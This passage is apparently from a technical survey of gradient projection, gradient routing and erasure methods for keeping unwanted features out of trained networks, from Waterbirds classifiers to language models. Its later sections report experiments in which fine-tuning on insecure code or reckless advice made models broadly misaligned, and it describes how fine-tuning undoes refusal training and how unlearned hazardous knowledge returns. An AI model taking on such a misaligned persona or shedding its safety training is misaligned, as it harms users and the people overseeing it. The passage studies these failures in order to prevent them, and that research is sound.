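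Cloud and colleagues add new neurons to a language model, route the unwanted data to them during training, then delete those neurons and briefly fine-tune the rest of the model to repair the damage. They tried a simpler version on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing just 20 tokens (words or word fragments) related to virology to 80 existing neurons in each of eight layers. After deletion, repair and retraining on two hazardous biology texts, the model's loss was 0.18 higher than before deletion on other such texts and 0.03 higher on general text. The increase on the hazardous texts was almost as large when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the loss, so the deleted neurons had also held related knowledge.

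Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. Once the designated neurons help predict related text, the prediction error falls, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing. Gradient projection does not set aside any neurons to absorb a spurious feature.

Cloud and colleagues mask gradients as they pass through activations, which also changes the signal to earlier layers. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) mask the weight gradients instead, so unwanted data cannot update the protected weights but backpropagation is otherwise normal. On ordinary data, they also switch off the weights designated for unwanted data in the forward pass, so that the network learns to work without them. In an experiment on English and Spanish stories, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled and therefore unmasked. After they deleted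 the designated weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each sensitive topic its own removable module. A single training run can then replace several runs on filtered data. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had much the same effect as leaving its topic out of the training data.

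*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends routing to models that already have the unwanted knowledge. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. REX adds new experts, directs hazardous text to them and continues training so that the original experts gradually lose the unwanted knowledge. Removing the new experts and then applying light conventional unlearning lowered a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on hazardous biology questions by 48.4 points, while its general-knowledge score changed by less than 3 points.

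This form of routing is difficult to apply to Waterbirds because it needs some examples that teach the unwanted capability and others that don't, and every photograph of a bird also has a background. If an image's whole gradient were sent to a removable part of the network, what the network learns about the bird would go there too.

### Keeping safety training intact

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can undo this, even when the new data is harmless. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, try to prevent this with a method called GuardSpace. They run several hundred harmful prompts through the original model and collect each layer's inputs X. They then compute a projector P onto the null space of XXᵀ, the directions that these prompts do not use. During fine-tuning, the layer computes

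(W′ + BAP)x

where B and A are trainable LoRA factors and W′ is frozen. For an input x from one of the harmful prompts, Px = 0, so the layer's response stays the same whatever happens to B and A.

Like OPLoRA, GuardSpace builds its projection into the adapter, so the optimiser cannot reintroduce the components that the projection removes. The frozen weights still receive the whole input, so this isn't activation projection in the usual sense.

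GuardSpace also starts B and A from the parts of the original weights that matter least for the harmful prompts, instead of starting B at zero. To separate the effect of this initialization from that of P, Zhang and colleagues ran the method with and without P on fine-tuning data in which 10% of the examples were unsafe.

| Model and task | Harmful answers, without P | Harmful answers, with P | Task accuracy, without P | Task accuracy, with P |
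|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, maths problems | 52.0% | 3.6% | 28.6% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, news topics | 58.8% | 2.4% | 91.7% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, maths problems | 61.6% | 12.4% | 50.8% | 49.0% |
| Mistral-7B, news topics | 57.6% | 11.6% | 90.2% | 88.3% |

The projector accounts for nearly all of the safety benefit, but it lowers accuracy by between 0.6 and 6.1 points. Before fine-tuning, the two models gave harmful answers 4.4% and 10.4% of the time, so GuardSpace roughly preserved their original behaviour. It needs enough prompts to cover the relevant directions. With 120 prompts instead of 520, the harmful rate on the first task was 24.8%. On Gemma-2-9B, adding safety examples to the training data matched GuardSpace's harmful rate and gave 6 points more accuracy on maths problems.

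These results are relevant to spurious features because the projection worked even though the unsafe examples trained the model to answer harmful requests. However, it protects the model's response to the whole harmful prompt. If a prompt's inputs lie in the protected subspace at every layer, the entire output stays fixed, by the same argument as in continual learning. This can't work for a bird classifier, because freezing its response to whole images would also stop it from learning about the birds.

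### What each use protects and removes

| Use | What the projection keeps fixed | What should disappear | Loss that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | responses to inputs from old tasks | nothing | none |
| Unlearning | responses to retained data, or the loss on it | the effect of the forget set | a separate forget loss |
| Safety-preserving fine-tuning | responses to harmful prompts | nothing | none |
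| Blocking a spurious feature | the response to the nuisance subspace | any existing dependence on the feature | none |

Blocking a spurious feature is the only use where something may need to disappear but no loss removes it.

In the two-feature regression from earlier, an unlearning method with a separate loss could start from the ordinary weights of (0.6, 0.4), hold the core weight fixed and penalise the spurious weight until it reached zero. This would cut the error from 0.56 to 0.40 on data where the correlation no longer holds. Training could then resume with the spurious axis projected out and end at (0.8, 0), as it does when the spurious weight is cleared directly. In a real network, the penalty would need a way to measure dependence on the background, such as pairs of images showing the same bird on different backgrounds.

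### Does removed knowledge come back?

Unlearned knowledge often returns after a little more training. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes a model to scramble its activations on the data it is meant to forget. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, RMU lowered the Qwen model's score on hazardous biology questions from 83.2% to 44.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised it to 78.3%. This recovery suggests that RMU had suppressed the knowledge without removing it from the weights.

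REX's score rose much less, from 32.4% to 42.8%. But REX restores the hazardous experts for this fine-tuning and removes them again before release, so they can absorb some of the relearned knowledge. Someone who fine-tunes the released model would not have those experts, so the knowledge might return faster.

Shilov and colleagues compared suppressed knowledge with knowledge that a model had largely never learned. They removed biology from models trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of biology and other articles until their loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model. This took 13 million tokens of biology text after RMU, and 92 million both after gradient routing and for a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects. Even a model that has never seen the data can learn it later, and Roland and colleagues expect filtered models to recover partially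 when fine-tuned on enough of the removed data.

This gives some support to blocking a spurious feature from the start. If a network has never depended on the background, later training has no suppressed dependence to revive. But a network fine-tuned from a pretrained model probably encodes backgrounds already, and may need only a small change in later layers to start using them. A shortcut is also usually easier to learn than a large body of facts like biology, so the slow relearning of biology doesn't imply that a blocked shortcut would return slowly.

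Filtering also removes the data that teaches the unwanted knowledge, while gradient projection leaves the biased images in the training set. The speed of relearning could be a useful test of the projection. If a protected network relearned the background shortcut much faster than a network trained on balanced images, the projection probably left much of the shortcut in place.

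## Does removing a subspace make a classifier stop using the spurious feature?

The most direct test of whether a classifier relies on the background is the swap described earlier, which shows it the same bird on two backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy needs only labelled images, but a low score can occur either because the network follows the background or because it is bad at recognising birds. For example, a network that guesses at random gets about half of every group right without relying on the background.

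The gaps in accuracy between groups help to separate these causes. Suppose a test set shows every landbird on both backgrounds, and a network classifies 90% of them correctly over land but only 50% over water. Changing the background must then change the answer for at least 40% of the landbirds. High worst-group accuracy limits how many answers the background can change. With two classes, an answer can change only if it is wrong on one of the two backgrounds, so if accuracy is at least *a* in every group, changing the background changes at most 2(1 − *a*) of the answers. When *a* is 95%, that is 10%.

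Matched pairs are hard to make for many features of text, as Kumar and colleagues point out, so researchers often use probes instead. If a probe can't detect the feature after an intervention, the network may still be using it. A different kind of probe might detect the feature, and a network can rely on a feature that no probe could recover from its output.

For example, suppose four images each have a bird coordinate and a background coordinate, in that order. The waterbirds are at (1, 1) over water and (3, −1) over land. The landbirds are at (−1, −1) over land and (−3, 1) over water. A classifier that adds the two coordinates gives both waterbirds a score of 2 and both landbirds a score of −2. It classifies all four correctly, and the score contains no information about the background, since each value occurs once over water and once over land. Yet moving the first waterbird to land, at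 (1, −1), lowers its score from 2 to 0, which is on the boundary between the classes.

### Adversarial debiasing

An early method that projects gradients to remove an unwanted dependence comes from fairness research. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train two networks together. The *predictor* performs the task, such as estimating whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The *adversary* is trained to recover a protected attribute, such as the person's sex, from the predictor's output.

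Let g be the gradient of the predictor's loss with respect to the predictor's weights, and let h be the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. The predictor moves against

d = g − (g·h / ‖h‖²)h − αh

where α is a positive number. The second term is a gradient projection. It removes the part of g that lies along h, so that learning the task does not change the adversary's loss, to first order. The third term deliberately makes the adversary worse. A small step of size η raises the adversary's loss by about ηα‖h‖².

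For example, let g = (3, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 1. Without the projection, the predictor would move against (2, 1), which still lowers the adversary's loss. With it, the predictor moves against d = (−1, 1), which raises the adversary's loss. This step also raises the predictor's own loss, because g·d is −2. A projection alone never raises the predictor's loss to first order, but it can't remove an existing dependence. Zhang and colleagues add that without the third term, −αh, the randomness of stochastic training would probably still help the adversary.

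Unlike blocking a fixed subspace, this method protects only the adversary's loss and recomputes the blocked direction at every step. The projection removes the component along h whichever way it points, so it also removes changes that would have made the adversary worse. The third term has to make up for this.

On census data, the full method lowered the predictor's accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5% and brought error rates for men and women within about one percentage point of each other. The gap narrowed partly because the model made more errors. It classified 6.5% of lower-earning women as high earners, up from 2.5%, and missed 43.5% of high-earning men, up from 36.7%. Zhang and colleagues compared the full update with ordinary training and an earlier adversarial method, but not with their own method without the projection, so the result doesn't show how much the projection contributed. Training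 was also unstable. They had to increase α and shrink the step size as training went on, and they report that poor settings make it diverge quickly.

In a smaller experiment, the predictor received a protected variable r, equal to 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement u whose average was r. Ordinary training gave both inputs a weight of 0.7. Adversarial training gave u a weight of 0.6 and r a weight of −0.6, which made the output proportional to u − r. This difference does not depend on r, because subtracting r leaves only the noise in u, so the adversary could not predict r from the output. But the predictor still used r, since changing r while u stays fixed changes the output.

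Independence is therefore a different goal from non-reliance, and a poor one for the bird problem. If every waterbird in training appears over water, an output that is independent of the background is also independent of the kind of bird, which makes it useless. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version in which the adversary receives the true label. With this training data, the adversary could predict the background from the label alone, so it would give the predictor no useful signal.

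### What adversaries fail to remove

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested a related method on tweets. Their adversary takes the encoder's final activation vector as input instead of the predictor's output. The method reverses the adversary's gradient before passing it to the encoder, but has no projection term. They balanced the data so that guessing an attribute would be right half the time.

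During training, the adversary's accuracy in predicting a tweet author's race, which the dataset's creators had inferred from dialect and location, fell to 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network with the same architecture as the adversary to predict race. It reached 56.0% accuracy on the same data and 59.7% on tweets not used in adversarial training. The table shows how well new networks recovered each attribute.

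| Main task | Attribute | Without an adversary | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether a tweet mentions another user | race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether a tweet mentions another user | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether a tweet mentions another user | age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable information about race in the first case, but little of the information about gender or age. Using five adversaries at once lowered the first figure to 54.8%, and no variant stopped the leakage completely. An adversary's score during training is therefore poor evidence even of what the activations encode, because it comes from one network trained against an encoder that keeps changing. These experiments did not test whether the classifiers relied on the encoded information. The balanced data gave the sentiment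 classifier little reason to use race, even if its activations still encoded it.

Kumar and colleagues also point out that training can favour a classifier that uses the spurious feature even when the adversary fails completely. In the four-image example, a classifier that uses only the bird coordinate has a margin of 1. Adding the background coordinate and scaling the weights to length one raises the margin to 1.41, and no adversary given the score can recover the background. A loss that rewards wide margins therefore favours the classifier that relies on the background.

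### Amnesic probing

Removing a feature and measuring the effect might show whether a model relies on it, even if probes can't. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to remove a linguistic property from BERT's final activations, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The input included each word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before removal was about 94%.

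Deleting any large set of directions can damage a network, so they also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
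| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage caused by removing the property. For example, a probe could detect the start of a phrase with accuracy far above the 59% it would get by always guessing the most common answer, yet removing that information left word prediction intact when the model could see the word. The effect also depended on the task. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

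In a second control, they gave the model the correct value of the removed property and retrained its output layer. When the property was part of speech, this restored the model's accuracy at predicting words, which suggests that the missing property caused most of the damage. When it was grammatical dependency, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%. In that case INLP had removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, so it must have removed much other information too.

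Kumar and colleagues argue that a drop in accuracy can mislead even after removing fewer directions. They applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the concept. Afterwards, the classifiers either used the concept or performed worse on the main task, whether or not the concept and the task were correlated. Someone using amnesic probing would have taken that drop as evidence that the original classifier relied on the concept. Unchanged accuracy is easier to interpret, as long as the removal was thorough.

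### Removal can reverse the shortcut

Probe-based removal deletes more of the core feature when the spurious feature predicts the label more strongly. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, INLP eventually reduced some classifiers to random guessing. In a 2024 study, Holstege and colleagues found a similar pattern on Waterbirds. They fine-tuned an image network, removed the background from its last-layer activations and refitted a linear classifier. Their method, which estimates the bird and background directions jointly, outperformed INLP and LEACE, especially when the background was highly correlated with the label, but it also lost accuracy as that correlation rose.

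After INLP or LEACE, the classifier did much worse on common combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on rare ones. It still used the background, but with the opposite meaning. In one image, a classifier treated with INLP used the water behind a waterbird as evidence for a landbird. This matches the earlier calculation, in which removing the difference of means from data with a 95% correlation left the bird coordinate minus 0.9 times the background.

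More recent methods are designed to avoid this by learning both features. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) trains one branch of a network to predict the class and another to predict the spurious feature, and uses projections between the branches to preserve class information.

### Penalising reliance

Another approach leaves the feature in place and adds a loss that discourages the network from using it. In work from the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel and colleagues split a network into an *encoder*, which turns an image into an activation vector z, and a *readout*, which turns z into a class score s(z). Let v be the background direction, scaled to length one. Their simplest penalty changes the training loss to

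L = task loss + λ · average of (∇s(z)·v)²

The dot product is the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves along v, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A version called Gradient × Input multiplies this rate by z·v, the image's position along v. Another, called Shuffle, replaces that position with another image's and penalises any change in the score. This is a background swap inside the network, so how well it works is limited by how accurately v is estimated.

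In the two-feature regression from earlier, the rate of change is just the spurious weight w_s, so the penalty is λw_s². Training then ends at

w_s = 0.3 / (0.75 + 2λ) and w_c = 0.8 − 0.5w_s

With λ = 1, the weights are about 0.11 for the spurious feature and 0.75 for the core one. When the correlation breaks, the error is 0.37, compared with 0.56 for ordinary training. The penalty adds a loss that reduces existing dependence on the spurious feature, so training reaches the same result from any starting weights. Gradient projection has no such loss and would have left a spurious weight of 0.4 unchanged.

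Some dependence remains in this example because using the spurious feature improves the fit. If the background and the bird predict the training labels equally well, ignoring the background does not worsen the fit. Fel and colleagues prove that in this case, for a linear readout on fixed activations, any positive λ gives a solution that ignores v.

### With a frozen encoder, removal works

To compare penalties with erasure, Fel and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds, in which the background always matched the type of bird. They tested on 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds, so a high worst-group accuracy also limits how many answers a background swap could change. They estimated v as a difference of means from 64 birds, each also shown on both backgrounds. These pairs include the combinations missing from the training set, so the method still needs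 some data that breaks the correlation, but it doesn't need labels for the type of bird in each pair. They averaged all results over three training runs.

The encoder was DINOv2, which had already learned general image features without labels. With the encoder frozen and only the readout trained, all seven penalties tested reached more than 95% worst-group accuracy with a linear readout and more than 94% with a nonlinear one. LEACE, INLP and projecting out v gave comparable accuracy. All of these methods came close to the accuracy of training on balanced data.

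For a linear readout, the refitting theorem of Holstege and colleagues helps explain why projection and LEACE gave such similar results. Fel and colleagues also used matched pairs, so the direction they removed contained little information about the bird.

Their projection acted on activations, but the result should carry over to gradient projection if the readout's first layer starts with no weight along v. The layer then gives the same output for z as for z with its background component removed, so under plain gradient descent, projecting the activations and projecting the gradients produce the same losses and steps.

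After a penalty, a probe using the original background direction detected the background as well as before, because the encoder had not changed. After erasure, the same probe did little better than chance. Both kinds of classifier had largely stopped relying on the background, so the probe's accuracy did not show whether a classifier used it.

The choice of direction had a much larger effect than the choice of penalty. In a separate test with a frozen encoder, worst-group accuracy was about 90% when penalising the difference of means, about 80% when penalising the direction of a logistic probe, and 61% to 63% when penalising the direction that best separated the backgrounds by a least-squares criterion. This fits the earlier correlated-noise example, where the best direction for detecting a feature differed from the direction in which the feature changed the activations.

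Fel and colleagues also tested chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the presence of a chest drain, the usual treatment, predicted the label perfectly. With a frozen medical encoder, ordinary training reached 33.3% worst-group accuracy and balanced training reached 56.0%. Both penalties and erasure closed most of that gap. But even balanced training was barely better than guessing on its worst group, so the drain was only part of the problem. Each test group had only 25 patients, which makes small differences unreliable. Using eight directions worked better than using one, perhaps because drains vary in position and angle.

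*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes a similar result for text. Gender perfectly predicted profession in a set of biographies, and a classifier trained on a language model's activations was 63% accurate on balanced data. After researchers removed features they judged irrelevant to profession and retrained the classifier, accuracy rose to 93%. In a replication that removed 55 features, average accuracy was 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was 76%. Removing only 10 features from just after the model's input layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, so most of the benefit came from features of individual words.

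### With a trainable encoder, the result depends on the layer

Fel and colleagues trained all of DINOv2 on their version of Waterbirds. Ordinary training reached 51.6% worst-group accuracy, and penalties at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. The researchers recomputed the background direction every 100 steps because the encoder can shift its representation of the background away from a fixed direction.

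These penalties changed the encoder in different ways. Fel and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random water image higher than a random land image (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). After the simplest penalty, the original background direction still had an AUROC close to 1. After the penalties that gave the highest accuracy, its AUROC fell towards chance, and a newly trained nonlinear probe also failed to tell water from land.

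The formula for Gradient × Input shows how this can happen. The penalty is the square of a product, so training can lower it either by making the score less sensitive to v or by shrinking the image's component along v. The second option removes the background from the activations, but it isn't available when the encoder is frozen.

Erasure at an earlier layer was less successful. Fel and colleagues applied the same methods at block 9, an intermediate layer, and kept training the whole network. Penalties reached 85.9% to 93.8% worst-group accuracy and outperformed projection, LEACE and INLP. The penalties also left the background readable, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for the original direction.

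After LEACE, by contrast, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 at block 9, and a newly fitted linear probe for the background reached only 0.59. But a nonlinear probe at the same layer scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. LEACE makes the average activations for water and land equal, but the two sets can still vary in different ways, and later layers can turn that difference back into a linear signal.

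The lower worst-group accuracy suggests that the classifier used the recovered signal, although damage to the bird features could also have contributed. Either way, a failed linear probe at block 9 would not have reliably indicated what the rest of the network could use.

A different method trains the encoder to stop using selected directions. *Learning to Predict Zero* (2026) first trains a small linear layer to recognise the spurious feature, in this case an artificial style added to the images, using data in which style and label are balanced. The rows of its weight matrix W are perpendicular and have length one, so they define a nuisance subspace. The method then trains the encoder on the main task while also minimising

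‖Wz‖²

which is the squared length of the part of the activation z that lies in that subspace. In the two-unit example from earlier, a gull over the sea at (3, 2) has a squared length of 9 along the background axis. Training would push the encoder to place it nearer to (0, 2). Keeping the rows of W perpendicular and of length one prevents the method from reducing the penalty by shrinking W itself.

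The experiments used three sets of small images, including handwritten digits, in which style and label had a correlation of 0.99. The method made the style harder for a linear probe to read and kept accuracy competitive. It sometimes improved accuracy when the correlation changed, for example on photographs of house numbers, but stronger removal reduced performance on the main task. A linear probe measures whether the network encodes the style, so accuracy under a changed correlation is better evidence of whether the classifier relies on it. Linear probes can also miss encoded information, as one did after LEACE at block 9, when a nonlinear probe could still read the background.

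Gradient projection works best when the encoder is frozen. If the direction is accurate and the readout starts with no weight along it, training cannot make the readout use it, and the encoder cannot move the background elsewhere. If the encoder is trainable, projecting only the readout's gradient leaves the encoder free to represent the background in other directions that the readout can use. Blocking a direction in one matrix at an intermediate layer protects even less, because residual connections carry the same activations past that matrix to later layers. Most fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so the good results with frozen encoders may not hold there.

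## Does gradient projection keep a fine-tuned language model from picking up an unwanted trait?

Three sets of experiments have tested gradient projection while fine-tuning language models, mostly on emergent misalignment, and their results conflict. GRASP eliminated the misbehaviour in a large coding model. In a different model, projecting a subspace out of the weight gradient had no effect, although projecting the same subspace out of the activations prevented the misbehaviour entirely. The third set blocked gradients flowing back through activations, and this worked in one model but failed in another.

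### GRASP on insecure code

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then asked it eight general questions, 100 times each. Another language model scored each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. A stricter version counted only those that also scored at least 50 for coherence.

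The task score is how often the model wrote vulnerable code when given 1,000 new coding prompts. A high score is good here because the aim is for the model to learn this narrow task without the broad trait.

| Training | Epochs | Misaligned and coherent | Misaligned, no coherence filter | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2 | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| GRASP | 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
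| GRASP | 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction | 1 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction | 2 | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |

The gap between 4.0% and 59.1% suggests that most of the ordinary model's low-scoring answers were incoherent. The 4.0%, about 32 of the 800 answers, is therefore the better measure of emergent misalignment. GRASP reduced both rates to zero, but with only 800 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%.

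After two epochs (passes through the training data), GRASP's task score was 7.7 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning. A third epoch closed most of this gap without bringing the misalignment back. GRASP raised the original model's score of 39.9% by 52 points, compared with 54 for ordinary fine-tuning.

GRASP blocks one dimension per matrix and preserves the task score. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the blocked direction must carry the trait, because blocking the task's direction would have destroyed the task. But a model can often learn a task just as well without the direction it would otherwise have used most, so the preserved score shows only that the task did not need the blocked direction.

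The last two rows of the table come from a version of the method that uses labels. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues had a judge sort answers from the ordinary fine-tune into aligned and misaligned, then used the difference between the two groups' mean activations as the direction in the gradient projection. Misalignment was 0.6% after one epoch and 3.3% after two. They attribute the increase to the model re-encoding the persona along new directions.

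A simpler explanation is that the labelled direction never gave much protection. There is no ordinary one-epoch run to compare with, and the low task score of 78.8% shows that the model had learned less after one epoch. After two epochs, the labelled version gave about 26 coherent misaligned answers, compared with 32 for ordinary fine-tuning, a difference that could easily be chance. The labelled version did cut the unfiltered rate from 59.1% to 9.8%, but perhaps mainly by reducing incoherent answers.

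The comparison between the labelled direction and GRASP after two epochs is more informative, because the model, the data and the amount of training were the same. The model gave 26 misaligned answers with the labelled direction and none with GRASP, so in this model a direction from the weight changes worked better than one from the activations.

### Medical advice and political slant

The second test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller chat model, and 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues wanted the model to keep giving such advice on medical questions but behave normally elsewhere. They scored its medical answers from 0 to 5 on how closely each one followed the instructions used to generate the training data. They also tried projecting GRASP's output directions out of the activations, either during training or only when the trained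 model answered questions.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Medical score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| Activation projection during training | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| Activation projection when answering | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |

GRASP reduced misaligned answers from about 22 to about 4 and left the medical score unchanged. Projecting the activations when answering gave a similar rate of misaligned answers, but the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 general questions and engaged with only a third of the medical ones. Projecting the activations during training gave about ten misaligned answers and the best medical score. The difference between ten and four is too small to show that GRASP prevented misalignment better.

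For the third test, they fine-tuned the same small model on 3,407 posts from personal finance forums on Reddit. 70% of the posts leaned right and the rest were neutral. They then collected 600 continuations that the model wrote for prompts on topics such as healthcare, immigration and gun control. A judge scored each continuation 1 if it leaned right, 0 if it leaned left and 0.5 otherwise.

The average rose from 0.336 before fine-tuning to 0.473 after, a drift of 0.137. With GRASP it rose to 0.397, a drift of 0.061. Projecting the activations while the model answered gave 0.416, which is within about one standard error of GRASP's result.

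Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also report that the substance of the model's financial advice scored 0.99 on a five-point scale with GRASP, up from 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning. The model scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so training on Reddit posts made its advice worse and GRASP reduced the decline. On both measures, the GRASP model lies between the original model and the ordinary fine-tune, as it would if the projection had simply made fine-tuning less effective.

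That explanation doesn't fit the insecure-code result, where the model trained with GRASP learned nearly the whole task and still showed no misalignment. But none of the three tests included a control that blocked a different direction. A random direction would be a weak control, since a random pair of directions contains almost none of a weight change. Better controls would block the second-largest direction, or the largest direction from a fine-tune on the educational version of the insecure code. If either also removed the misalignment, GRASP's success would not depend on having found the malicious trait.

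The experiments also lack repeated training runs, so they don't show how much the misalignment rate varies by chance from one run to another.

### The same subspace in activations and in weight gradients

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, includes the controls that GRASP's experiments lack. Nadaf found the subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning it. The model wrote a neutral answer to each prompt, then read that answer twice, once after an instruction that described the author as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the author as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description. The main directions of these differences gave a subspace of up to four dimensions at each of three layers.

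The subspace affects behaviour. When Nadaf added its leading direction to the original model's activations, the share of misaligned answers rose with the amount added and reached 45.4%, while nearly all answers stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. In one set of runs, Nadaf projected the subspace out of the activations at the three layers during training and tested the model with the normal forward pass. In another set, Nadaf trained only the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. A left projection applied to the gradient of LoRA's factor B blocked the subspaces from all three layers at once, up to 12 output directions in total. The table also gives the share of answers to financial questions that still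 contained the reckless advice the model was trained on.

| What training blocked | Misaligned answers | Reckless financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace, in activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace, in activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Nothing, training two matrices per layer | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Persona subspace, in the weight gradient | 26.6% | 81.9% |
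| All but the persona subspace, in the weight gradient | 11.5% | 50.7% |

Activation projection prevented the misalignment completely, even after a second epoch and with training data about extreme sports. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Nadaf points out that this is partly an artefact of the measurement, because both results come from the same alignment score. Any method that makes every answer look responsible will also appear to destroy the ability to give reckless advice. The projection may have removed a misaligned persona or the model's ability to represent any bad character.

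Activation projection doesn't always have this drawback. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA and projected a single persona direction out of its later layers during training. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control. Writing insecure code may have less to do with character than giving reckless financial advice does, which would make it easier for the projection to separate the task from the persona.

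The timing of the projection also matters. When Nadaf projected the subspace out of an already misaligned model as it answered questions, misalignment fell only from 27.9% to 17.7%. The model evidently needed the subspace to learn the trait but could partly express the trait without it.

Projecting the same subspace out of the weight gradient made no difference. This can't be because the projection was too small, since blocking 12 output directions in a matrix with 5,120 inputs removes 61,440 dimensions, while GRASP removes one. The projection also covered both kinds of matrix that training could change, so the misalignment did not enter through another one. The last row shows that weight changes inside the subspace can produce some misalignment too, although that model also learned much less of the narrow behaviour.

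### A subspace taken from weight changes

Nadaf next tried eight directions shared by the output sides of three published models' weight changes. Each model had been trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. An ordinary fine-tune on risky financial advice put 17.1% of factor B's squared size into the subspace spanned by these directions, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Projecting the subspace out of the gradient reduced this to 0.08%, so the constraint held well despite the optimiser.

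The effect on behaviour was much smaller. Nadaf measured it mainly through a log-probability margin, which is the log-probability the model gives to a misaligned answer minus the log-probability it gives to an aligned one, so lower is better. The projection lowered the average margin by 0.541, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size lowered it by 0.149. When Nadaf averaged over questions that were variants of the same prompt, the reduction was 0.647 with a p-value of 0.052, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Each condition had a single training run.

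These reductions are tiny compared with the change fine-tuning causes. On the same kind of test, the average margin was about −79 for the original model and −35 after ordinary fine-tuning. If those two measurements are comparable, the projection reversed roughly 1% of the change. The share of misaligned answers fell from 22.6% to 20.9%, which is within sampling error for about 700 answers per model. Nadaf did not judge the answers of the model with the random projection.

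The projection more clearly reduced the model's ability to write as a bad character on request. A second margin, measured on prompts such as writing a villain's dialogue, fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random projection left it at 9.56. So this subspace matters to how the model represents bad authors, but blocking it damaged this legitimate ability far more than it reduced the unwanted trait.

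Nadaf also tried subtracting the persona component directly from the three published models' weight changes, but this did not selectively reduce their misalignment. That component made up only about 0.3% of the change, compared with about 0.2% expected for 12 random directions out of 5,120. Fine-tuning barely writes to the persona subspace directly, so the gradient projection had almost nothing to remove, which helps explain why it had no effect.

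Another edit removed the subspace from six matrices of the original model. Adding the persona direction to the activations still produced misaligned tendencies, at the same dose as before the edit. That test is hard for any such edit to pass, because adding the direction bypasses the edited matrices. But Nadaf also extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model and found that about 97% of it lay inside the removed subspace. The model could still produce activations there, presumably through its many unedited matrices.

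### Separating the two effects of CAFT

Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, is an earlier method that projects unwanted directions out of a model's activations during training. It first fine-tunes a model in the ordinary way and looks for the main directions in which its activations have changed. A researcher then inspects these directions and chooses the ones that seem to represent the unwanted concept. Finally, CAFT fine-tunes the model again from its original weights, projecting out the chosen directions during training but not at test time.

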